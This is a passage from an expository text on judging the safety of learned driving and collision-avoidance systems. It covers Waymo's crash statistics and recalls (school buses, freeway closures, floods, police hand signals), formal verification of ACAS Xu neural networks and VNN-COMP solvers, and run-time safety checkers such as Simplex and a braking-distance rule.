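### What the mileage supports on deaths

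The Institute found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars up to the end of 2024. In the same areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of none, so the absence of fatal crashes is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in this respect.

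The later total is close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. The table gives the probability that a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would match or beat each possible record.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
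| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 or fewer | 1.7% |
| 2 or fewer | 6% |
| 3 or fewer | 15% |

Waymo's 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it cannot replace a count of fatal crashes. At least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo cars since 2024. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider.

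With two fatal crashes, the evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal-crash rate than human drivers would fall just short of the usual 95% confidence. Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused either crash. But if researchers excluded these two, a fair comparison would also have to exclude crashes in which someone else hit the human driver, and the expected number of fatal crashes would then be lower than six.

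The calculation also treats 271 million miles as a test of one system, but no single release was on the road long enough to provide much evidence about deaths. NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo had passed 100 million miles that July and was driving about two million a week. At that pace, a release that stays on the road for nine weeks covers 18 million miles. Human drivers would be involved in about 0.4 fatal crashes over that distance.

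### What investigators learn from one crash

A single crash is nearly useless for estimating a crash rate, but it can expose a design fault that even a precise rate would not reveal. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined the design of Uber's software and its record of the last few seconds, and found that the designers had not allowed for jaywalkers.

In 2023 a car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later took action against Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. Fleet statistics depend on companies reporting honestly. The Institute counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but Cruise had not published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. We can therefore infer little about other companies from Waymo's good results, and the companies with poor results may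 be the least willing to publish.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Her injuries were minor. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (Shepardson 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the braking would have removed almost 90% of it.

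The braking seems to have worked well, but 17 mph may still have been too fast for that place and time. According to the NTSB, the crash happened at about 8:30 on a school morning, on a stretch with a 25 mph limit about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school. The NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations, but they cannot determine from the low impact speed or the fleet's average whether 17 mph was a sensible speed there.

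### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, signals that require other traffic to wait. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down the other side of the bus.

NHTSA learned from the news media that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus, and it opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency said similar incidents had probably happened before, given the miles Waymo was driving.

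Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority" vehicles such as public buses and school buses. This feature caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

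If this account is right, a change to one part of the software exposed a fault in how it worked with another part. The new predictions may well have been better on average, and testing them alone would not have shown that a car could now treat its own lawful waiting as an obstruction. It is unclear from the filing whether the changed part was learned, so this is evidence about the risks of updates, and only possibly about those of retraining.

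Counts of the incidents differ because people counted different things. Waymo attributed 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to this fault. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo dated 24 November, referred to 19 illegal passes that the Austin school district had documented. The district later raised its count to 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

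Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, when all 3,067 affected cars already had the new software. A recall of this kind is a legal notice of a safety defect and does not require the cars to go to a garage. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district had reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, though some of those cars may not yet have had the new version. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused.

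### The remote assistant's answer

A late update cannot explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus, and three other cars then passed the bus.

The Waymo prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the car but doesn't drive it, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. While the car waited for a reply, a fourth car passed the bus. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. Another car followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus without hitting anybody.

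Many safety engineers want a system to ask for help when it is unsure. Here the car had already stopped, correctly, and the advice made its behaviour worse. The public account includes the assistant's answer but not the reason for it. The assistant may have misread the video, had a poor view, or felt pressed for time. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The incident matters for testing because the human assistant is part of the system. The November update changed how the car weighed the risk of blocking a bus, but no improvement to that judgement would correct a wrong answer from the assistant. To estimate how often Waymo's cars pass school buses illegally, engineers need to know how often the cars ask for advice and how often the advice is wrong. A simulation would miss these errors if it tested only the software or assumed that assistants never make mistakes.

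The incident also shows that human driving is a weak standard. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Waymo could have driven better than the average driver on that street and still broken a rule meant to protect children.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had stopped school-bus safety violations. The agency announced the inquiry three days later. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the November 2025 fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

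Both statements can be true, and neither settles how well the fix worked. Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them less frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars passed 20 buses illegally in the nine weeks between mid-September and the fix, and 30 in the next 27 school weeks. Most incidents then came after the fix, but the weekly number fell by half. If the fleet was also driving more, the rate per mile fell by more than half. The later incidents do show that the fix was incomplete.

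Waymo's months without citations are good evidence of improvement. The company had counted 12 citations in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 34 over 20 school weeks, so receiving none by chance would be extremely unlikely.

But citations are an imperfect count of illegal passes. The first event in Waymo's chronology, on 22 September 2025, brought no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. Local enforcement may also vary. A better measure would be illegal passes per stopped school bus the cars met, but neither citations nor mileage shows how many stopped buses they met.

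Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault, but this is weak evidence too. If the 19 passes in Austin and the six in Atlanta are treated as a sample, 25 passes without hitting anyone support only the claim that fewer than about 11% of such passes would hit someone, the same limit as for SMIRK's 25 simulated encounters. Even a 1% risk per pass would be intolerable around children.

### Closed freeway lanes

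In the areas that the Institute studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Teoh and colleagues excluded these crashes because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years. The study's 50 million miles therefore provide no evidence about freeway driving. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first reported series of failures came the following spring, when one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

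Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) gives 12 June as the date of Waymo's report, but one published version is dated 17 June. An amended version with details of the remedy followed on 2 July. New software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

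*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, citing the later recall documents, that Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. The last three appear to be the incident that California's Department of Motor Vehicles described, in which three Waymos drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280.

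California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting on 11 November, though the department announced the ban only on 17 November. The department's reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before the cars can return, Waymo has to show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

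Waymo replied that the incidents near Burlingame had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state. It also stopped freeway driving elsewhere while it evaluated its performance. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November Waymo filed the second freeway recall while it was still developing a remedy.

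### One fault in many cars

The 13 incursions in April and May happened on only three dates, involving one, five and seven cars. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the 13 events may be statistically closer to three independent trials than to 13. The pedestrians that SMIRK missed clustered in the same way on a smaller scale.

Identical driving systems can repeat the same error, which is a problem for safety as well as for statistics. A human driver who misreads a set of cones may alert the drivers behind by braking or getting stuck. But seven identical systems can each misread the cones in turn, exposing the construction crew to seven errors that a count of crashes per million miles leaves out if none causes a crash.

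According to Waymo, the cars in the spring events entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" because they did not recognise the zones. These faults need different repairs, since a better detector would not stop a car that recognised a closed lane but entered it to avoid another hazard.

The cause of the autumn incursions is even less certain. They might have come from the old fault in a new form, from a weakness that the June update introduced, or from layouts that no earlier incident had included. The repeated incidents make it plausible that the cars had never learned the general rule about closed lanes, but they do not prove it, because the cars could also have learned the rule and failed to detect that it applied.

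The incidents also do not show that the June software had no effect. The fleet may have covered many more freeway miles in the autumn, and outsiders cannot compare incident rates without the mileage figures. But Waymo had considered the fix good enough to resume service, and its later decision to stop freeway driving is strong evidence that the fix was inadequate.

### Floodwater and police signals

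Two other recalls show different ways a good average safety record can hide a gap. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car met a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The detector worked, so the fault was in how the car responded.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain by restricting where and when they could drive if there was a raised risk of floods on faster roads. This can make the fleet safer before anyone knows how to correct the behaviour, but it relies on predicting where the water will be, and a burst water main could still flood a fast road on a dry day.

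The other recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver would normally assume that an officer hidden behind a passing truck still wants the traffic to wait. The failure may resemble that of the Uber software in Tempe, which discarded useful information about the pedestrian's earlier positions, but the public account of the Waymo collision does not establish that its software lost similar information.

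The vehicle counts in these recalls change from one to the next:

| Recall filed | Behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | Software, completed 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions on driving; final remedy in development when filed |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, completed 29 June |
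| 19 November 2026 | Entered and stayed in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving stopped; software in development |
| 19 November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | 4,488 | Software, completed 6 November |

Most of the increase probably reflects a growing fleet, but the recalls also cover different cars. The school-bus recall and the June freeway recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the others included the sixth. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions one report that gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls. That is also the number in the June recall, so the figure may come from a mix-up between the two. The query into the school-bus fix covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the school-bus recall, and the reason is not public.

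Waymo's totals include every car with the affected software, whether or not it ever misbehaved, so comparing them does not show how often the cars failed. Thirteen incursions led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles because all of those vehicles could have done the same thing.

### Low crash rates and broken rules

Waymo's crash record and its recalls measure different things. In the nine weeks when cars with the school-bus fault were on the road, the fleet drove about 18 million miles. At the rates in the Institute's study, Waymo's cars would have had about 23 police-reportable crashes over that distance, and human drivers about 73. The illegal passes added nothing to Waymo's total because no car hit anyone. The fleet could therefore have had a much lower crash rate than human drivers in the same weeks that its cars were repeatedly driving past children getting off buses.

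The Institute's study could not have detected the fault because its data ended in December 2024, eight months before the release that caused the problem. The freeway failures were missing because the cars had not yet driven on freeways without a human. The flooding recall covered systems dating back to March 2022, so that weakness may have been present during most of the study. The cars may have met too few floods on faster roads for it to show.

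The finding that Waymo's cars crash less often still stands. The average crash rate is the most useful number for a passenger choosing a ride on the streets the study covered, and a few dozen traffic violations are a poor reason to prefer a human driver with three times the crash rate. But a construction worker behind a line of cones needs to know how often the cars enter closed lanes when they encounter them. Calculating that rate requires counting the lane closures the cars encounter, because miles driven elsewhere don't measure the worker's risk.

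Testing a repair has a similar limit. When engineers correct a reported case, they can replay it and confirm that the new software handles it. This is worth doing, but it tests the software on the same example they used to write the correction. In the braking example, engineers who learned that a car following Rule 8 had driven over someone lying in the road by day could add that case to the training data. Rule 4 would then fit all the data, but a car following it would brake for that person by day and still drive over them at night.

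A stronger test would use cases the engineers had kept out of the repair. They could correct the failure to notice ramp-closure signs, for example, and then test the new version on cones, barriers, parked work trucks and officers waving traffic aside. Success would be evidence that the software had learned something closer to the general rule.

Waymo's freeway record includes an accidental version of this test. After the April incidents in Phoenix, the company took measures to make its cars better at recognising closures. In May, at a different closure in California's Bay Area, cones marked off the lane beside the cars, and seven cars drove between the cones.

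## Mathematical proofs and run-time checks

Engineers at Waymo could replay every lane closure in their records and still not know how the cars would behave at the next one. A mathematical proof can remove that kind of doubt because it covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. To construct the proof, engineers have to describe the set, the system and the required output exactly.

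### Turn advice for unmanned aircraft

Researchers have studied such proofs most closely on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the "intruder". Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so they trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Unlike a pedestrian detector, these networks therefore had a ready source of right answers.

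Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. It takes five numbers: the distance *ρ* and direction *θ* to the intruder, the intruder's heading *ψ* relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. It returns a score for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

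Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. The third forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In feet, radians and feet per second, they defined that situation as

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

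For every input in this range, some turn must have a lower score than "clear of conflict":

$$s_{\text{clear}} > \min(s_{\text{weak left}},\ s_{\text{weak right}},\ s_{\text{strong left}},\ s_{\text{strong right}})$$

The range contains infinitely many inputs, so no number of simulated encounters could cover it.

### How a solver splits the problem

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the case for every unit is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard methods solve quickly.

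Suppose a tiny network has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and computes

$$y = \max(0,\ x+2) - \max(0,\ x)$$

Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 2. Since *x* + 2 is always at least 1, the first unit always returns *x* + 2, so only the second unit needs to be split into cases. If *x* is zero or more, *y* = (*x* + 2) − *x* = 2. If *x* is negative, *y* = *x* + 2, which is less than 2. This proves the property for every *x* in the range without running the network on any of them.

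An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases by searching for a counterexample, an input in the range that leads to the forbidden output. It temporarily lets some units break the max rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only if repeated repairs fail. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the others. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

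Reluplex proved the third property for 42 networks in just under eight hours. Katz and colleagues had left out three networks, which handle encounters where the aircraft will not reach the same altitude for at least 60 seconds. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that two of those three violate the property. This is probably harmless, because at these speeds the aircraft pass each other within a second, long before they are level. The property was worded too broadly, and somebody had to notice this before choosing which networks to test.

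The second property was too broad as well. It requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers then judged the behaviour acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Verification had worked correctly, but on a specification that failed validation. A counterexample to the eighth property, however, exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

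### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

A network can satisfy the third property without preventing a collision. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn of three degrees per second moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. Aircraft already at the same altitude will therefore come within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, which engineers count as a near mid-air collision.

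Preventing a collision depends on earlier advice and on how the aircraft responded to it. A proof of safety therefore has to cover the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next piece. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the ACAS Xu networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

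Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the prototype could not be proved safe, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from all possible near collisions, which they divided into small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this step until no positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, the distance at which an encounter begins.

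Bak and Tran kept the number of cases finite by rounding the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds to a grid and calculating the networks' inputs from the rounded values. Some encounters in the rounded system ended in a near collision. Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks failed too. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

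Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already proved safety results for two simpler systems modelled on the ACAS X family. They calculated a set containing every position the aircraft could reach, and proved that it included no near collision as long as accelerations and turn rates stayed within stated limits. When they relaxed the limits far enough, the proof failed. The failure does not mean the aircraft would collide, because the calculated set also contains positions that no real encounter reaches. Bak and Tran's counterexamples are stronger evidence of danger because they are specific flights that anyone can replay in the model.

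### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare solvers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 solvers in July 2026.

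In 2017 Reluplex took about 2.7 hours on average for each successful proof of the first ACAS Xu property, and ran out of time on four networks. In 2026 three solvers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. The fastest current methods first replace each unit with simple upper and lower bounds, which graphics processors can calculate for many cases at once. They split units only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

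The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table gives its results on five kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | What the solver had to prove or refute | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows a rule throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate is valid in every state within stated bounds | 12 of 12 |
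| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to one brightness step | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after changes to some or all of the pixels | 18 of 18 |

The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to what solvers can prove about it. Solvers handled VGG-16 but struggled with vision transformers less than a thousandth of its size, which use more complicated operations. The kind of property matters more than size. The rules about whole ranges of encounters or states apply to small networks with a few inputs, while the results for large networks cover slightly altered versions of particular images.

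Eight of the 13 solvers gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner gave one, and the solver in fourth place gave 94. Another solver, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 vision-transformer cases. The test can't confirm this, because its designers had removed the cases for which they could find a counterexample, so a solver that always answered "holds" would rarely have been contradicted. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors in the main track, and its developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues want every solver to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Engineers would then need to trust only the checking program, which can be much simpler than a solver.

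### Images without a formula

The ACAS Xu properties can be written because the inputs already have a meaning. For example, an angle *θ* near zero means "straight ahead". But a camera image consists of thousands of brightness values, and there is no known formula for the combinations that show a pedestrian, though such a formula could itself be used as the detector.

Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness. They take an image *x*⁰ and require that the network *F* give the same answer for every image close to it:

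$$\text{if } |x_i - x^0_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } F(x) = F(x^0)$$

In the vision-transformer test, an image has 3,072 brightness values and *ε* is one step on a scale of 255. Each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, so one proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² digital images. That number has 1,466 digits, and no test could cover so many images. But they would all look the same to a person, and if the original shows someone standing, none of them shows that person lying down. The proof also doesn't establish that the answer is right. If a detector misses the fallen pedestrian in the original image, a proof of robustness guarantees that it will miss that person in all the others.

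Even this limited guarantee comes with lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be provably robust. One classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and the solver could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct label under changes of two brightness steps. A network trained to withstand eight steps classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

Changes with a physical meaning are more relevant to a car, but the ones tested so far are small. In the indoor object test, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 15 m/s covers in less than a millionth of a second. Another test in the competition uses a generator, a network that creates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the solver checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested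 distance. The winner found counterexamples in 12 of 21 cases and proved the property in 8. This test is closer to what a braking system needs because it varies a few meaningful numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. But the result covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that real streets look like them.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues concluded that existing methods could not provide provable guarantees for learning-enabled components, and proposed statistical guarantees instead. One of their reasons was that solvers could handle either small networks or changes to only a few input values. The VGG-16 results have made this objection partly out of date. Their other main reason, the lack of a specification, is as strong as before. Statistical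 guarantees also require the large numbers of test cases that proof was supposed to avoid.

### An untrusted controller with a fallback

Engineers can leave the learned component unverified and put a run-time checker between it and the brakes. A common arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A complex controller that engineers do not fully trust normally runs the system, and the checker switches control to a much simpler fallback controller when necessary.

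The checker must act while the fallback can still prevent an accident. It permits the complex controller's next action only if the car will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, meaning a state from which the fallback could stop it safely. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, however strange the complex controller's choices are.

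This argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain it every week, or let it learn on the road, without repeating the proof. The water heater was similar, in that a separate monitor made its adaptation harmless. But the arrangement needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop on a city street, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

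Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a way to prove such claims about software and physical motion together. The engineer writes a program *α* that contains both the controller's possible choices and the differential equations for the motion. The formula

$$P \rightarrow [\alpha]\,Q$$

means that if *P* is true at the start, *Q* is true after every possible run of *α*. A program called KeYmaera X helps to construct the proof and checks each step.

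Writing the formula forces engineers to state assumptions they might otherwise overlook. Platzer's example is a ball that falls from a height *H* and bounces. The first version of the formula for the seemingly obvious claim that the ball never rises above *H* is false, because it allows the ball to be thrown upwards at the start. The formula becomes provable after Platzer adds assumptions, including that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls downwards.

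ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives a run-time checker from the finished proof. While the system runs, the checker compares the controller's choices and the measured motion with what the model permits. If they differ, the proof may no longer apply, and the system switches to its fallback. Platzer reports that researchers have put such checkers around controllers that learn by trial and error.

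### A braking rule

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a car approaching a stop sign. The car may always brake, but it may do anything else only if it will still be able to stop after the next interval. Let *d* be the distance to the sign, *v* the speed, *a* the deceleration the brakes achieve, *t* the longest time between decisions, and *A* the highest acceleration the controller can request. In this notation, the condition is

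$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + \left(\frac{A}{a} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A t^2}{2} + vt\right)$$

If the car does not accelerate, *A* is zero and the rule becomes

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + vt$$

The term *vt* is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and *v*²/2*a* is the distance it then needs to stop. The same rule works for a stationary person in the road if the engineers add a margin so that the car stops short of them.

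At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with *t* = 0.5 seconds, the car travels 7.5 metres before braking. If the brakes achieve 6 m/s², it needs another 18.75 metres to stop, so the rule requires about 26 metres. If the controller could accelerate the car at 2 m/s² during the half second, the requirement rises to about 29 metres. Without that acceleration, but on a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 37.5 metres and the total is 45 metres.

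Suppose the checker assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² on that wet road. It lets the car continue until the person is 26 metres away, and the car hits them at about 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h. The proof is valid and the program follows the rule exactly, but the assumed braking rate is too high.

Engineers could assume 3 m/s² everywhere, but on dry roads the checker would intervene when the person was 45 metres away, almost 20 metres earlier than necessary. This would cause some of the needless braking that the SMIRK team considered potentially fatal. The car could instead estimate how slippery the road is, but it gets the most direct evidence only when it brakes, which may be too late.

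The proof also assumes that the car still has room to stop when the rule first applies. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead, no permitted action will prevent a collision at this speed. SMIRK's two simulated collisions were of this kind. For the proof to cover such cases, the car would have to slow down before anyone appeared, and the rule would need an assumption about where people might be hidden from view.

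The distance *d* causes the most trouble. The rule specifies exactly how to use *d*, but the value may come from a learned detector. As with a perception contract, engineers can add a margin to allow for a known error. But if the detector misses the person altogether, the checker may receive the distance to a wall farther down the street, and the rule permits the car to continue.

### The model and the road

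In a 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, the philosopher James Fetzer drew a general conclusion from this kind of gap. He argued that a proof can establish what follows from a description of a program, but that only experience can support claims about how the program will behave on a machine, because running it is a physical process. The article started a long argument among computer scientists, some of whom thought it misrepresented what they claimed for their proofs.

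Edward Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on cyber-physical systems, argues that scientists usually change a model to match the thing they are studying, whereas engineers can also change the thing to match the model. Chip makers do this so well that programmers can normally treat a processor as a perfect logical machine. In the braking rule, engineers can build the computer so that it reliably decides within half a second, but they cannot make the wet road match the model. Rohrs and colleagues' adaptive controller had a correct proof but failed because the real system contained a lag that the model left out.

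Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions behind most proofs about such machines: the system knows where the relevant objects are, the designers know what the other vehicles and people might do, and the equations of motion are accurate enough. They reject replacing proof with statistics because of the amount of driving this would require. Instead, they want the system to check its assumptions in operation and revise its model when those assumptions fail. In experiments with a video game, a program that learned the effects of its own actions derived better safety limits than those based on the researchers' initial assumptions. Such learning makes the system more adaptable, but its safety limits then depend on what it has learned.

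The best reply to Fetzer is that a proof leaves fewer and simpler claims to test. If the car could stop when the person first came into its path, and the software follows the rule, it can fail only if at least one of the rule's inputs is wrong:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{person missed}) + P(\text{distance overestimated}) + P(\text{braking below } a) + P(\text{delay above } t)$$

This holds even if the errors tend to occur together, so engineers don't have to assume they are independent. Some of the terms are also much easier to test than a whole car in traffic. Weaker braking always means a longer stopping distance, so a test with the worst permitted tyres on the most slippery permitted surface also covers the better combinations. Like Littlewood's simple backup, the checker may be simple enough for people to believe that it has no faults.

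The first term shrinks much less, because nobody can identify the hardest pedestrian to detect and conclude that all the others are easier. Suppose the target is one failure in 100,000 dangerous situations and the engineers allow a tenth of that for each of the other three terms. The detector may then miss at most seven people in a million. By the 3/*r* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 430,000 situations without a miss, more than the 300,000 needed to test the whole system directly. The proof makes the rest of the argument much stronger, but it does not reduce the testing the detector needs.

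### Checks for unfamiliar inputs

Another checker could monitor the detector's input and raise an alarm when an image differs too much from the training data. The car could then slow down or hand control to a fallback that does not rely on the detector. SMIRK's outlier check works similarly, but it discards the detections it flags instead of slowing the car. It rejected about 3% of the real pedestrians as unfamiliar.

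Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) measured the opposite error, in which a check accepts unfamiliar images. Their network had learned to recognise ten kinds of object, and the unfamiliar images came from a different collection. They set each check to accept 95% of familiar images. A simple check based on the network's confidence also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Their improved method, ODIN, reduced this to 4.3%.

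That is a large improvement, but a car could not use the check at this setting. If a camera takes ten images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images causes one false alarm every two seconds on average. If one image in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, only about 2% of the alarms are justified. Making the check less strict would reduce the false alarms, but it would also accept more unfamiliar images.

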